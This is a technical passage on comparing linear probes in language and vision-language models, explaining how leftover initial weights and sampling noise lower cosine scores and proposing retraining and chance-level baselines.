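For example, suppose the third entry of the hidden state is zero in every training example. A row that starts with a weight of 0.7 on that entry still has 0.7 after training, and a row that starts with −0.4 still has −0.4. Both weights fit the training data equally well. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates can leave the span of the training examples. But without a penalty, removing the leftover weights still wouldn't lower the loss.

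The size of the problem depends on the width of the hidden state. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, gives a width of 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3-VL type. For a 2-billion-parameter model, a file on Hugging Face gives 2,048 as the width of the image encoder's output, which presumably matches the language model's. With 936 training pictures, these widths give:

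| Model | Width | Dimensions orthogonal to the training data | Share of the starting weights' squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4,096 | At least 3,160 | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2,048 | At least 1,112 | 54% |

The last column is the share of the starting weights that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged on average, if the 936 hidden states are linearly independent. InternVL2-1B may not have this problem, because the hidden states of 936 pictures could span all of its dimensions if its width is about 900. Starting weights could still remain along directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, because the gradients there are small.

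### How noise lowers the cosine

Suppose two probes for the same label learn the same unit vector s, plus noise vectors n₁ and n₂, each of length r, so their weights are s + n₁ and s + n₂. Assume the noise vectors are orthogonal to s and to each other, which is nearly true of independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions.

The dot product of the two weight vectors is s·s = 1, because every other term is zero. Each vector has length √(1 + r²), so

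cosine = 1/(1 + r²)

| Noise relative to the learned part, r | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 |

The cosine falls to 0.5 when the noise has the same length as the learned part and to 0.1 when it is three times as long, even though the learned part is the same in both probes.

With several outputs, the same calculation applies to each direction separately. If the learned part has strength σ along one direction and the noise has length n, the cosine for that direction is σ²/(σ² + n²). The cosine is 0.9 when the learned part is three times as strong as the noise and 0.1 when it is a third as strong. This matches the vision transformer study, which found stable directions at the top of the SVD and unstable ones further down.

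To estimate r for Qwen3-VL-8B, suppose a researcher trains a logistic probe with the machine-learning library PyTorch. By default, PyTorch draws each starting weight of a linear layer at random between −1/√d and 1/√d, so a row of weights has a length of about 0.58. The part of that row orthogonal to 936 training examples is about 0.58 × √0.77, or 0.51, long.

The length of the learned part depends on the hidden states. If the states for two counts are 40 apart along the learned direction, a weight vector of length 0.25 is enough to shift a logit by 10. Then r is 0.51/0.25, or about 2, and two probes for the same label would have a cosine of about 0.2. Longer training lowers r, because the learned part of an unpenalised probe keeps growing after the probe classifies every example correctly, though slowly. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained their probes for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the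 data, but don't report the lengths of the weights, so r is unknown for their probes.

Leftover weights can also raise a score. If a ground-truth probe and an output probe start from the same random weights, their noise is identical and its dot product with itself is r². If the learned parts have cosine c, the cosine between the probes is

(c + r²)/(1 + r²)

With r = 3, two probes that started from the same weights and learned orthogonal directions would still have a cosine of 0.9. Leftover starting weights can therefore explain the low scores in the counting study only if the two probes in a pair started from different weights, and the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

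An L2 penalty gradually removes the leftover part. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights and the step size is η, each step multiplies the leftover part by 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, about 67% of it remains after 2,000 steps. Starting a logistic probe with all its weights at zero is simpler because it leaves nothing to remove. This doesn't work for circular probes, where the angle of a point at the origin is undefined, or for MLPs, whose weights would barely train from zero.

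### Retraining on different samples

Once the starting weights no longer matter, the training sample is the main remaining source of noise. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten probes, each on a different set of 500 examples, to detect toxic text from the hidden states of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. The probes shared a label and layer, and all used standardised hidden states and an L2 penalty, but the average cosine between pairs was only 0.25. In the noise formula, this corresponds to r = √3, or about 1.7. A ground-truth probe and an output probe with a cosine of 0.25 could therefore be no more different than two probes trained for the same label on different examples.

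The baseline was much higher in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which trained probes on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona. The probes' weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with those of a probe trained on the original model, even though fine-tuning had changed the hidden states. These probes were trained with a strong L2 penalty and on the same four datasets as the original probe, so the comparison left out most of the sampling noise. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap between 0.25 and 0.97 comes from the penalty.

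A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy. As the penalty grows, the weights of a binary logistic probe approach the direction of the difference between the class averages, so the probe becomes what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern instead of a filter. Such a probe may be very stable because it no longer cancels out irrelevant variation. A researcher who raises the penalty to improve the baseline should therefore check that accuracy has not fallen.

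When new data is unavailable, researchers can resample the data they have. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a test for probes that detect moral concepts such as care and fairness. Each probe is trained on 32 matched pairs of moral and neutral sentences, which gives only 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions. The test draws 32 pairs with replacement, retrains the probe, and measures the cosine between the new direction and the original. It repeats this 200 times and counts a direction as stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

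This test is lenient because the two probes share training data. A resample of 32 pairs contains about 64% of the distinct pairs on average, and the original probe was also trained on all of those. The probes therefore share much of their sampling noise, so their cosine is likely to be higher than that of probes trained on separate samples. New synthetic counting pictures are easy to generate, and training the second probe on them avoids this problem.

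The baseline also depends on the similarity measure. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) refitted a detector of AI-generated pictures five times and compared the fits with the covariance-weighted cosine from the previous section. The decision boundary was reproducible, but the individual axes of an eight-dimensional version of the detector were not. A covariance-weighted score isn't affected by leftover weights along directions in which the hidden states don't vary, so its retraining baseline can be high when the plain cosine's is low. The baseline should therefore use the same measure as the main result.

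### A chance level for cyclic arithmetic

The retraining baseline gives a reasonable upper limit for a score, and a chance level gives a lower one. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give an example of a chance level in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

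Part of their evidence comes from comparing subspaces across these tasks. They found the subspaces by intervention instead of training probes. They searched for directions in the hidden state where copying the component along those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. The best subspaces for the answer had 8 dimensions in the month and weekday tasks, and 16 in the hour and ordinary addition tasks.

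Feucht and colleagues compared the answer subspaces using the mean cosine of the principal angles, the same calculation as the last three steps of weight SVCCA. They estimated the chance level from 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden space, the chance-level formula gives a root mean square cosine of √(16/4,096), or about 0.06. The overlap between the answer subspaces rose far above the random baseline around layers 16 to 20, where the model does the addition. The baseline is slightly too high for months and weekdays, because two random 8-dimensional subspaces overlap less than two 16-dimensional ones, so using it doesn't exaggerate their similarity.

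However, the search for each subspace began among the principal components that account for at least 90% of the variance in the hidden states. If the tasks shared 200 such components and the subspaces stayed within them, the root mean square cosine between two unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces would be about 0.28. Drawing the random subspaces from the same components would give a fairer baseline.

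Both the overlap and an intervention experiment support the conclusion. Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of the shared subspaces from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. The model then output the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

### A protocol for comparing probes

A sound comparison of a ground-truth probe with an output probe needs both baselines. For logistic probes, the steps could be:

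1. Train both kinds of probe at the same layer and token position, with the same preprocessing and penalty. Repeat the comparison at several layers instead of choosing the best layer for each probe.
2. Start the weights at zero, or train with a penalty until the leftover starting weights are gone. Centre the rows before taking the SVD.
3. Choose one k for all comparisons, no larger than the number of dimensions that affect the answer, and report all k cosines as well as their mean.
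4. Train each kind of probe on many separate samples. Score ground-truth probes against each other, output probes against each other, and ground-truth probes against output probes, always pairing probes from different samples.
5. Shuffle the labels, train more probes and score them against the ground-truth probes.
6. Score about 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same k.

Of the two chance levels, the one from shuffled labels is usually more realistic, for the reasons given in the section on SVCCA.

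Here are two hypothetical sets of results, both with a score of 0.2 between the ground-truth and output probes:

| Comparison | Noisy probes | Stable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth against output | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ground-truth against ground-truth | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Output against output | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Ground-truth against shuffled labels | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.04 |

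The noise formula gives a way to interpret them. If the learned directions of the two kinds of probe have cosine c, noise multiplies it by the square root of the product of the two retraining baselines. Dividing by that square root gives an estimate of c:

- noisy probes: 0.20/√(0.25 × 0.20) = 0.89
- stable probes: 0.20/√(0.90 × 0.85) = 0.23

The learned directions nearly coincide in the first case and are far apart in the second. Statisticians use the same correction, the correction for attenuation, when correlating two noisy measurements. It is exact only for single directions with independent noise, and it holds for a subspace score only if noise affects all k directions about equally. It also becomes unreliable when a retraining baseline is close to the chance level, because a small error in the baseline then changes the estimate greatly.

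In that case, it is better to reduce the noise by averaging the weights of m logistic probes trained on separate samples, which divides r² by m. For Wehner and Fritz's probes, r² is 3, so two averages of five probes each should have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 3/5), or 0.63, instead of 0.25. Averaging works because each row of a logistic probe has a fixed meaning. It would not work for the hidden units of an MLP, which have no fixed order.
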